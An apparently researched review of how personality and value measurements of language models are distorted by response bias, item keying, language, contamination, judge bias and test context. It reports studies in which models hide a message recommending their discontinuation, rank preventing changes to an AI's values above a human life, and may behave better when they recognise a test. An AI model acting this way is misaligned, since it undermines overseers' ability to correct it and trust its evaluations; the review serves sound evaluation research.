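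Meyer and colleagues gave the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, with no persona assigned, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Neuroticism has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. The correlation between the two sets was +0.68 across models, which gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84 per cent. Across people it was −0.82, which gives (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9 per cent. Across the five traits, the bias share ranged from 81 to 90 per cent in models and from 9 to 16 per cent in people.

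These figures are shares of the variance between respondents, so they depend on how much both the trait and the bias vary. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the trait has one of 0.8, bias accounts for 0.16/0.80, or 20 per cent, of the variance. If every developer trained its models towards the same trait level and the trait's standard deviation fell to 0.2, the share would rise to 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent, even though no model had become more biased. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the models varied little in the trait and a lot in the bias, while people showed the opposite pattern.

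Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. Excluding them lowers the correlation for neuroticism to +0.59, which still implies a bias share of about 80 per cent. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten commercial models were less biased; their typical bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice theirs on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for separate conclusions, so the 84 per cent figure mainly describes small and medium-sized open models.

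The cause of the bias is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, and that the lean is stable within each model, so it is not noise. Training that taught models to agree with everything would not explain this difference, because they should then all lean towards agreement, as the three models that Sühr and colleagues tested in 2023 did.

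### Why unbalanced questionnaires look reliable

A trait score combines the two sets of items after the researcher has flipped the reverse-keyed ones. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the expected score under Meyer and colleagues' model is

θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels out only when half the items are forward-keyed and half are reverse-keyed. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 0.75 would score 3.75 on an all-forward questionnaire, 3.0 on a balanced one and 2.25 on an all-reverse one. The model's profile therefore depends partly on which items are chosen.

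Bias can also make the items seem to agree. Researchers usually report agreement among k items as Cronbach's alpha, which depends on their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a ten-item questionnaire measures only bias. After flipping, items with the same keying correlate 0.6 and items with opposite keying correlate −0.6.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average correlation | Cronbach's alpha |
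|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

None of the agreement here comes from a trait, even though an alpha of 0.94 would normally count as excellent. The negative alpha shows that the items do not form a scale.

Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern across 29 instruments, which were the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk preference (questionnaires and behavioural tasks). The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation among its items (a correlation of −0.95). That average was 0.61 for instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and near zero for balanced ones. In people, the relation was much weaker (−0.41), and answers to the items in balanced instruments still agreed.

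Replacing a questionnaire with a set of choices doesn't by itself remove response bias. In a behavioural task, keying means the position of the answer that indicates the trait. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to choose option B regardless of content looks like a risk-taker. If the riskier gamble's position varies, the same bias makes the model's risk-taking look inconsistent. The lowest alpha in the study, −0.52, came from a behavioural task.

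In one of the gambling tasks, the position of the options depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a respondent who was cautious about gains and bold about losses could appear biased towards one option. But this problem affects only one of the 29 instruments, and the overall pattern persisted under ten ways of presenting the items and extracting the answers, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95.

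### Looking for five factors

If bias or a general tendency to give answers that look good drives the responses, items should not group into the five traits found in people. Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with personas from Serapio-García and colleagues' study and did not find the five-factor pattern. For people, giving each Big Five trait three narrower factors raised the comparative fit index (CFI) from 0.79 to 0.90, and adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brought the fit to an acceptable level or close to it. For GPT-4 answering all the items in one conversation, the narrower factors lowered the CFI from 0.78 to 0.55. With the extra factor for agreement, the calculation did not converge for any model.

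The pattern failed in every model, so Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings and intercepts between models and people. Yet alpha was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2 under the same conditions, so anyone who checked only reliability would have considered the result a success.

One possible explanation is that many items, such as those about going to parties, do not suit a language model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed five Big Five questionnaires and found that the original items did not describe language models adequately, but that adapted items could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one trait.

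The adaptation makes awkward wording a less likely explanation for this result. The result also fits *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), an earlier conceptual paper from the same group, which lists six defining characteristics of personality and concludes that models' test responses fully satisfy none of them. But the four traits could have merged for more than one reason. A bias towards high numbers raises several trait scores together on an unbalanced questionnaire, and a tendency to give flattering answers would do so even on a balanced one.

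In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues say that a failure of invariance between people and models means either that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in models, if it exists there at all. The factor results don't show which explanation is right, but they mean that a model's extraversion score can't be read against human norms, as if the model were a person with the same score.

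### Answering to look good

Balanced keying does not remove the effect of social desirability. A model that answers so as to appear calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". Because its answers depend on the content of both items, Meyer and colleagues' method counts them as low neuroticism. If all models do this to the same extent, it shifts their average score without adding to the differences between them.

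Okada and colleagues tested how much models change their questionnaire answers to make a good impression. They gave nine commercial models 50 personas with known Big Five levels. Each model answered 60 statements twice in each persona, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The effect size was the average change in the estimated trait divided by the standard deviation of the changes. On ordinary rating scales, every model's scores shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits, to a degree comparable with people told to fake their answers.

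The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs. Each pair joined two statements about different traits whose desirability differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. The model had to choose the more accurate statement and rate how much more accurate it was, so it could not endorse every desirable statement. This format greatly reduced the effect of the instruction for most models. The resulting scores matched the personas' intended traits somewhat less well, though their correlation with the intended levels usually stayed above 0.5.

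This experiment shows that answers on rating scales are easy to fake, but not how much a model inflates its answers when nobody asks it to. Okada and colleagues cite work by Salecha and co-authors in which models' answers moved towards desirable profiles when the models could tell they were taking a personality test. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have had only the first stage of training, with versions trained to follow instructions. The later training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits.

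That comparison probably mixes more than one change. Serapio-García and colleagues found that base models gave very unreliable answers, and a model that answers at random averages near the midpoint. Training could therefore raise a model's agreeableness score by making it more agreeable, by teaching it to present itself well, or just by making it respond to what the items say. Desirable answers may also be accurate, since developers train models to be helpful and even-tempered. Checking whether they are accurate requires comparing them with the model's behaviour.

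### Changing the language

The same model can get different scores in different languages. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that extraversion scores on one questionnaire were 8.2 per cent higher in Russian than in English. On a questionnaire about thinking styles, two scores were 5.6 and 6.0 per cent lower in French than in English.

Shao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Switching languages could raise one score and lower another in the same model, and the size of the change varied from model to model, so researchers cannot correct for language by subtracting the same amount from every score. GPT-5.4's scores changed least. On average, scores for respect for authority and for dominance were higher in Chinese, while scores for fairness and agreeableness were lower.

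Every model also left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34.1 per cent unanswered in English and 6.5 per cent in Chinese, so its average scores in the two languages are based on different sets of items.

These differences could come from the questionnaire or from the model's character. A translated item may be worded more strongly than the original, which would change its intercept. Or the model may have learned different attitudes from Chinese and English texts, in which case the trait itself would differ. Separating the two explanations requires the invariance tests described earlier, with enough respondents in each language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines political questionnaires and makes the connection to measurement invariance, but does not run a full latent variable test. In the work it reviews,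 the size and direction of the differences depend on the languages, the questionnaire and even its version.

Comparing models with national populations adds a further difficulty, because the human scale may not be invariant either. Didenko and colleagues note that only the "pro-choice" part of the Emancipative Values Index, which they use in their own benchmark, proved equivalent across countries. Refusals can also make a comparison impossible. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that one version of Llama 3.1 declined to judge homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, so it could not be placed on a widely used map of cultural values that requires answers to both questions.

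### Familiarity with published tests

Most standard questionnaires are available online, along with their scoring rules and decades of discussion. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four of these questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

The models could rarely reproduce items word for word. When the researchers hid an item's key word, the models supplied it 41 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. They were much better at identifying which trait or value an item measured, with an average F1 score of 0.95 (F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). When asked to choose answers that would produce a given score, the models missed the target by 0.44 points on average, and GPT-5 missed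 it by 0.11.

Han and colleagues interpret these results as contamination, meaning that the tests were in the training data. The recall of hidden words is the strongest evidence for this. Identifying the trait is weaker evidence, because understanding English is enough to see that "I am talkative" concerns extraversion. A comparison with newly written items would show how much of the 0.95 comes from memory. They also didn't test whether familiarity changes a model's scores when it answers normally.

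Familiarity may still help to explain why Meyer and colleagues measured less bias on personality questionnaires (0.30 on average) than on risk instruments (0.51). They suggest that training data contain more about personality tests. If so, models answer well-known questionnaires more coherently because they have learned how the answers fit together. This would improve the statistics without making the models' self-descriptions more accurate.

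### Evidence that answers carry information

In Serapio-García and colleagues' persona experiments, by contrast, the average correlation between trait scores on the two Big Five questionnaires was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model. Correlations between matching traits exceeded those between different traits by 0.48 and 0.51, above the required 0.40. For Llama 2, correlations between the two questionnaires were close to zero in the base versions and 0.59 to 0.82 in the versions trained for conversation.

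The researchers also compared the models' trait scores with their scores on 11 other questionnaires. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. For Flan-PaLM 540B, these correlations were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. In larger models, higher agreeableness was associated with lower aggression, as it is in people.

A further experiment used personas described with trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, from extremely low to extremely high. For 11 of 12 models, the intended level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The questionnaires had many reverse-keyed items, so a preference for certain numbers could not have produced that result, and the models must have been responding to both the personas and the items.

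Shao and colleagues gave nine models every questionnaire five times in each language, without personas, then trained classifiers to recognise which model had produced a set of answers. Classifiers that used the answers were right 81 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Those that used only the pattern of unanswered items were right 67 to 78 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on the other still reached 73 to 78 per cent accuracy.

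These profiles are reproducible, but they do not necessarily describe traits. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable within a model, so much of what the classifiers learned to recognise could be response bias, such as always choosing 4.

Bias cannot explain everything in the nine profiles, however. Most models rated kindness and fairness high and cruelty and dominance low, whereas a fixed preference for one end of the scale would have moved all these ratings in the same direction. The content of the items therefore affects at least the pattern the models share. Differences between models are harder to interpret. Kimi-K2, for example, scored highest on social dominance. It may favour hierarchy more than the others do, but a model whose answers depended less on the items' content would also score closer to the midpoint, and so higher than models that firmly reject dominance.

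In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models' scores varied significantly more on retesting than people's did and changed when the items were reworded. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' more favourable conclusion about stability, because they compared variation within a model with differences between models, not with variation in people, and kept the items the same. When they changed the instructions, GPT-5.4 changed little, but some other models changed more.

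### Respondents, models and keying

Much of the conflict disappears once one asks who the respondents were. Meyer and colleagues compared different models, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas within one model. The response equation predicts opposite results in the two cases, as in this invented example:

| Respondent | Trait | Bias | Forward average | Reverse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
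| Model A, reserved persona | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Model A, neutral persona | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model A, outgoing persona | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B, no persona | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model C, no persona | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model D, no persona | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Across the three personas, the forward and reverse averages have a correlation of −1, so the formula gives a bias share of zero. Model A is as biased as model D, but its bias is the same in every persona and so adds nothing to the differences between them. Across models B, C and D, the correlation is +1, and bias accounts for all the differences between the models. Serapio-García and colleagues' findings can therefore be correct without showing that questionnaires distinguish one model's usual character from another's.

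Sühr and colleagues also used personas, so the choice of respondents does not explain why they failed to find five factors. But the two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both tested GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For these models, Serapio-García and colleagues found that correlations between matching traits exceeded the others by only 0.28 and 0.39, short of the required 0.40. Sühr and colleagues also examined individual items, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues correlated total scores between questionnaires. Averaging many items can produce a sensible score even when the items do not form clean factors.

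The use of newer and larger models explains part of the remaining difference. Most of Shao and colleagues' nine models are proprietary, like the ten less biased models in Meyer and colleagues' study. If the trend has continued, the strongest models of late 2026 should be even less biased. However, less bias does not guarantee that the remaining differences between models reflect traits. If developers train their models towards the same agreeable character, there may be few personality differences left for a questionnaire to measure.

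Zierahn and colleagues' 3 per cent could reflect this. Such a small share can be consistent with classifiers that recognise models four times out of five, because small differences can be quite reproducible when averaged over many answers. If models account for 3 per cent of the variance in single answers, and the other 97 per cent varies independently from answer to answer, averaging 100 answers per model reduces that 97 to 0.97. The reliability of the averages is then 3/(3 + 0.97), or about 0.76. Contreras likewise found that 25 models had clearly different profiles on the 44-item Big Five Inventory.

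Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can help show whether those reproducible differences come from traits or from bias. Reporting the two scores separately would require no extra testing, and Shao and colleagues have published the raw answers needed to do it for their nine models. For questionnaires without reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the answer scale on half the items, so that 5 means "strongly disagree". Their experiments reversed the scale only for all items at once, which left the bias in place.

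## How behaviour is turned into a value score

Researchers usually check a model's self-reports against its behaviour. That behaviour may be a one-letter choice between two imagined events, a decision in a dilemma, written advice or a series of actions in a simulated office. Researchers score each of these differently, and each way of scoring has its own method effects.

### Choices between outcomes

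For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two events at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model which one it would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and showed the events in both orders.

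To turn the choices into scores, they used a Thurstonian model. It assumes that each event's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever event has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is 1, so the model picks x with a probability of Φ(0.8), or 79 per cent. In practice the researcher observes the percentages and works backwards, looking for the means and variances that best fit all the pairs at once.

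The choices reveal only differences in utility. Adding 1 to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so utilities have no natural zero. To get more interpretable numbers, Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities of different goods. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The logarithm can turn a moderate difference in utility into a large ratio. If a is 0.5 for both goods, a difference of 1.15 in b is enough for a rate of ten to one.

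The main method effect in forced choices is the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering A as the model's way of expressing indifference. As evidence, they show that fitted utilities predict other choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders. But a bias towards A would also determine the answer only when the options are close in value, and averaging would improve predictions by cancelling that bias.

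Position bias still affects the score after averaging over both orders. Suppose the difference between x and y is 0.5 on the scale inside Φ, and the label A adds 1 to whichever option carries it. The model then picks x 93 per cent of the time when x is A and 31 per cent when x is B, an average of 62 per cent. Without the bias it would pick x 69 per cent of the time. The researcher would estimate the difference as 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a model with a strong position bias looks more indifferent between the options than it is.

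The wording of the labels seems to matter less. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, each model's utilities remained highly correlated across the label sets, though they checked only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Forced choices can also show what a model gives weight to. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, described each option by four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and estimated each attribute's weight from a model's choices. The weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. But the attribute a model named as most important to its choice matched the one implied by the fitted weights only 61 per cent of the time.

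### Scenarios in which two values conflict

A model's choices between events such as receiving a kayak and reducing poverty show little about how it would resolve a practical dilemma. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 12 pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's circle and wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each. In one scenario, security conflicts with self-direction because a government plans to collect everyone's data to prevent terrorism. Varying the role, pressure and framing produced 1,440 questions, which they put to ten models.

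GPT-4o then rated each reply from 1 to 6 for how well it fitted a given value. The researchers subtracted each model's average from its scores to remove differences in style. If a model scores 5 on security, 4 on self-direction and 3 on hedonism, its centred scores are 1, 0 and −1. A model with scores of 4, 3 and 2 gets the same centred scores. Centred scores can therefore show that a model's replies fit security better than hedonism, but not that they fit security better than another model's replies do.

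The score also depends on which values the researcher sets against each other. Hedonism, for example, appears only in conflict with conformity and tradition, and it might score higher against values that models choose less often.

All ten models gave tradition and benevolence higher relative priority in the scenarios than in their answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64 points respectively. Nine of the ten gave conformity lower relative priority, by an average of 0.99 points. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that models express broad ideals in the abstract but become more pragmatic when they face a concrete conflict. Another possibility is that the scenarios make tradition easy to defend and conformity hard to defend, which would explain why nearly every model shifted in the same direction.

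Assigning a role changed the scores predictably. The researchers asked models to argue on behalf of a stakeholder who favoured a value, to answer neutrally, or to argue on behalf of a stakeholder who opposed it. The scores followed that order, from highest to lowest, for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. Models are supposed to follow such instructions, but a scenario that only hints at a role might also shift the score.

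### Open-ended answers and their raters

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turns questionnaire items about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, each with two opposing courses of action. A model gives its advice 20 times in its own words, and a second model, the judge, classifies which action each reply recommends. If 15 of the 20 replies recommend the empathetic action, the model scores 0.75.

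The researchers told the models to commit to one action, because models tend to hedge when they face a dilemma. The scores therefore describe what a model says to a user who insists on a clear recommendation. They also tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Even when ten people were evenly divided over a situation, more than 90 per cent of a typical model's replies recommended the same action. Twenty identical replies show that the model reliably recommends one action, but they don't show how easily its advice could change.

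Matching a reply to one of two actions is fairly easy for a judge. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. Rating a reply on a scale is harder. In the study of value conflicts, the correlations among GPT-4o, a second model and three people ranged from 0.735 to 0.804. GPT-4o agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another.

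The scoring method can change how many effects a study finds. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 open models and varied the sentence that framed each request. Of 140 framing effects, 21 were statistically significant when a model judged whether the replies complied, but only one was significant when the researchers scored the same replies by searching for keywords.

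Judges may also reward length. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and three other models compared the results. When the seven models were urged to try hard, their failure reports grew by 66 words on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. This may not be a bias, since the reports written with more urging also proposed more concrete remedies. Testing for bias would require varying the length while keeping the content the same.

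A judge may also favour text from its own model family, a bias called self-preference. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried to avoid it by having the judge match replies to actions without assessing their quality. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar bias when six models judged whether transcripts of real use came from a test. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.498 for transcripts from the judge's own family and 0.521 for the others, so self-preference was small at most. The bias could be larger when judges assess quality.

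Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than the rest, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT transcripts and 0.60 for Gemini transcripts. Li and colleagues attribute most of this effect to writing style. Choosing a judge from another developer would not remove this bias, because all the judges share it.

### Multi-step tasks

The most realistic tests give the model a job, often with tools such as an email account. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, uses 11 simulated workplaces in which a model can do something its users would not approve of. In one, the model chooses which Slack messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the AI. Leaving that message out counts as a violation. Another model decides whether a violation occurred, using a specific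 description of what to look for.

The rate of violations depends heavily on how researchers build the environment. In the first versions the models typically committed no violations, so Järviniemi and colleagues modified the environments until some did. If a model then commits violations in 5 per cent of runs, that rate reflects the modifications as well as the model.

They therefore concentrated on what makes the rate rise or fall. They varied 12 features independently, including whether the model's goals conflict with those of the people it works for and whether it faces replacement. Using 628,653 runs from 23 models, they fitted an equation of the form

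odds of a violation = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The term b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. If a goal conflict doubles the odds of a violation, a violation rate of 5 per cent rises to 9.5 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent rises to 67 per cent. The baseline still depends on how the researchers built the environment, but they can compare the doubling across environments.

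That comparison doesn't mean much unless the effects are consistent. Giving the model a goal or creating a conflict of goals increased violations in 92 per cent of the cases where it had a clear effect. Other features had less consistent effects. Adding irrelevant material to the environment increased violations among Anthropic's models and reduced them among Meta's, so a researcher could change how the two developers compare by making the simulated inbox longer. The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also add variation.

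### How far the setting moves the score

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether forced choices stay the same when a model makes them as part of a task. The study asked the same questions with no context and while the model was working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices. They saw the options in both orders and could reason briefly before answering.

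In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. Each test compared a model's choices on one trait between two contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of tests. For Llama 3.3 70B alone, changing the context also produced significant differences in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing the question and 5 per cent for changing the temperature.

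The second experiment fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair. The correlation can be high despite these changes because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no ordinary context would reverse those two. Among outcomes about saving human lives in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was only 0.71, averaged over the models.

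Trade-offs between outcomes were even less stable. The researchers measured them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Comparing the two extremes makes the variation look large; the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio jumps from 4 to 20. This may explain why about one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of 38 or more, but it affects the median less.

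Some of the shifts are in preferences that an alignment auditor would want to know about. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

These results do not prove that the model's values change, because a model writing a vlog script may choose what it expects the user to want to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open, but either explanation makes it risky to apply a score from one context to another. Removing the context does not solve the problem, because the bare question is also a setting with its own effect. With no context, all five models favoured countries of the Global North more than they did on average across the five settings.

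### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness or test awareness, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes it as "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But the researchers asked the models directly whether each transcript was a test, and a model might not make this distinction unprompted.

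Models may distinguish tests from real requests partly by recognising the format of a benchmark. Among the 37 open models that Nayan and colleagues tested, the best had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts whose format didn't always match their purpose, such as real requests that looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622.

Models rarely mention that they suspect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models could be used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7, but at most 6.1 per cent of any model's replies to an honesty benchmark contained even a weak sign of awareness. Across prompts, the activation scores and stated awareness were almost unrelated. *Towards Understanding Specification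 Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in a transcript therefore cannot conclude that the model did not notice it.

It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, models' compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0 per cent to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it said the situation was real. Both sentences may simply make the request seem more serious, so the first drop might not show that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

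Other studies also conflict on how much reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour. According to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models in another. This uncertainty already affects audits. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output so often included claims that it was being tested.

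Test awareness can distort comparisons between models, because models may differ in how often they recognise a test and how they behave when they do. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases, both in tests and in real use. Model B misbehaves in 20 per cent of cases in real use, but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Both models score 10 per cent on the test, even though B is twice as likely to misbehave in real use. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that takes a scenario for a simulation may decide that bad conduct there does no harm.

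### Should behaviour be the standard?

There is a strong case for judging questionnaires and probes by how well they agree with behaviour. A model's behaviour affects users regardless of its self-description, so these methods are useful to them mainly if they predict that behaviour. If a model rates itself as honest and then lies to its users, the natural conclusion is that the self-rating was wrong.

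A contrived task samples only a small part of a model's behaviour, and different tasks can give conflicting results. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to models' choices that predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay or report won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to try hard raised the figure for the same kinds of writing to 76.8 per cent, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect the improvement.

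The fitted preferences may still be meaningful. A model may not believe the sponsor is real, or it may do the job equally well whoever benefits, as most users would want. Consequences sometimes mattered, since models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. The utilities seem to predict other choices, but not how much effort a model makes. An auditor who checked the questionnaire only against choices would therefore reach a different verdict from one who checked it only against effort.

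Behavioural tests are also poor at detecting rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 runs has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Making the test more provocative will produce more cases but make it less like ordinary use.

Conduct in deployment is the right standard, but a behavioural task score only estimates it. When a questionnaire disagrees with a task, it makes sense to check how well the task agrees with other tasks meant to measure the same value before blaming the questionnaire. Suppose a questionnaire's honesty scores correlate 0.30 with scores on a set of pressure prompts. If two different behavioural tests of honesty correlate 0.80 with each other, the questionnaire is doing badly. If they correlate only 0.35, the questionnaire predicts the model's behaviour on the pressure prompts almost as well as another behavioural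 test would.

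## How well questionnaire answers match behaviour

Several research teams have given the same language models a questionnaire and a behavioural test, and the two sets of scores mostly correlate weakly. The main exception is when researchers ask a model about one specific behaviour and then test that behaviour in the same conversation. The studies use different respondents, so a weak correlation does not mean the same thing in all of them.

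### Broad traits and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. They then took four kinds of test adapted from psychology experiments:

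- For risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- For implicit bias, it matches words for two social groups with favourable and unfavourable words.
- For honesty, it answers factual questions, states how confident it is, and later states its confidence again.
- For sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it changes its answer.

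Honesty here means knowing how much one knows, so a model could do well on this test and still lie under pressure.

The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the association between each trait and task. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. About 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the expected direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across all the associations for each model, only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, with 82 per cent in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent.

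If the questionnaires and tasks were unrelated, about 5 per cent of the associations should have been significant. The 24 per cent therefore suggests that they are related, but the relation does not follow the human pattern. An association in the unexpected direction could still help to predict a model's behaviour if it were stable.

The design also made strong correlations unlikely. The respondents were 27 runs of each model, three for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations, so a questionnaire run and a task run shared only their settings. The analysis gave each prompt and temperature its own baseline, which removed much of the variation that the settings could have produced in both the answers and the behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a questionnaire can identify which of two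 models takes more risks.

A second experiment is more informative because the researchers created the differences themselves. They told the models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could identify from the scores which runs had this persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 36, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire scores but had no clear effect on risk-taking. The personas changed how the models described themselves much more than how they behaved. The small difference in sycophancy could still be consistent with the agreeable persona, because an agreeable character need not abandon its moral opinions whenever someone disagrees.

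### Questions written for language models

The Big Five might fail to predict language models' behaviour because these traits describe differences among people. Contreras tested this by writing 240 statements and 60 short scenarios about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Each of 25 models from early 2026 answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

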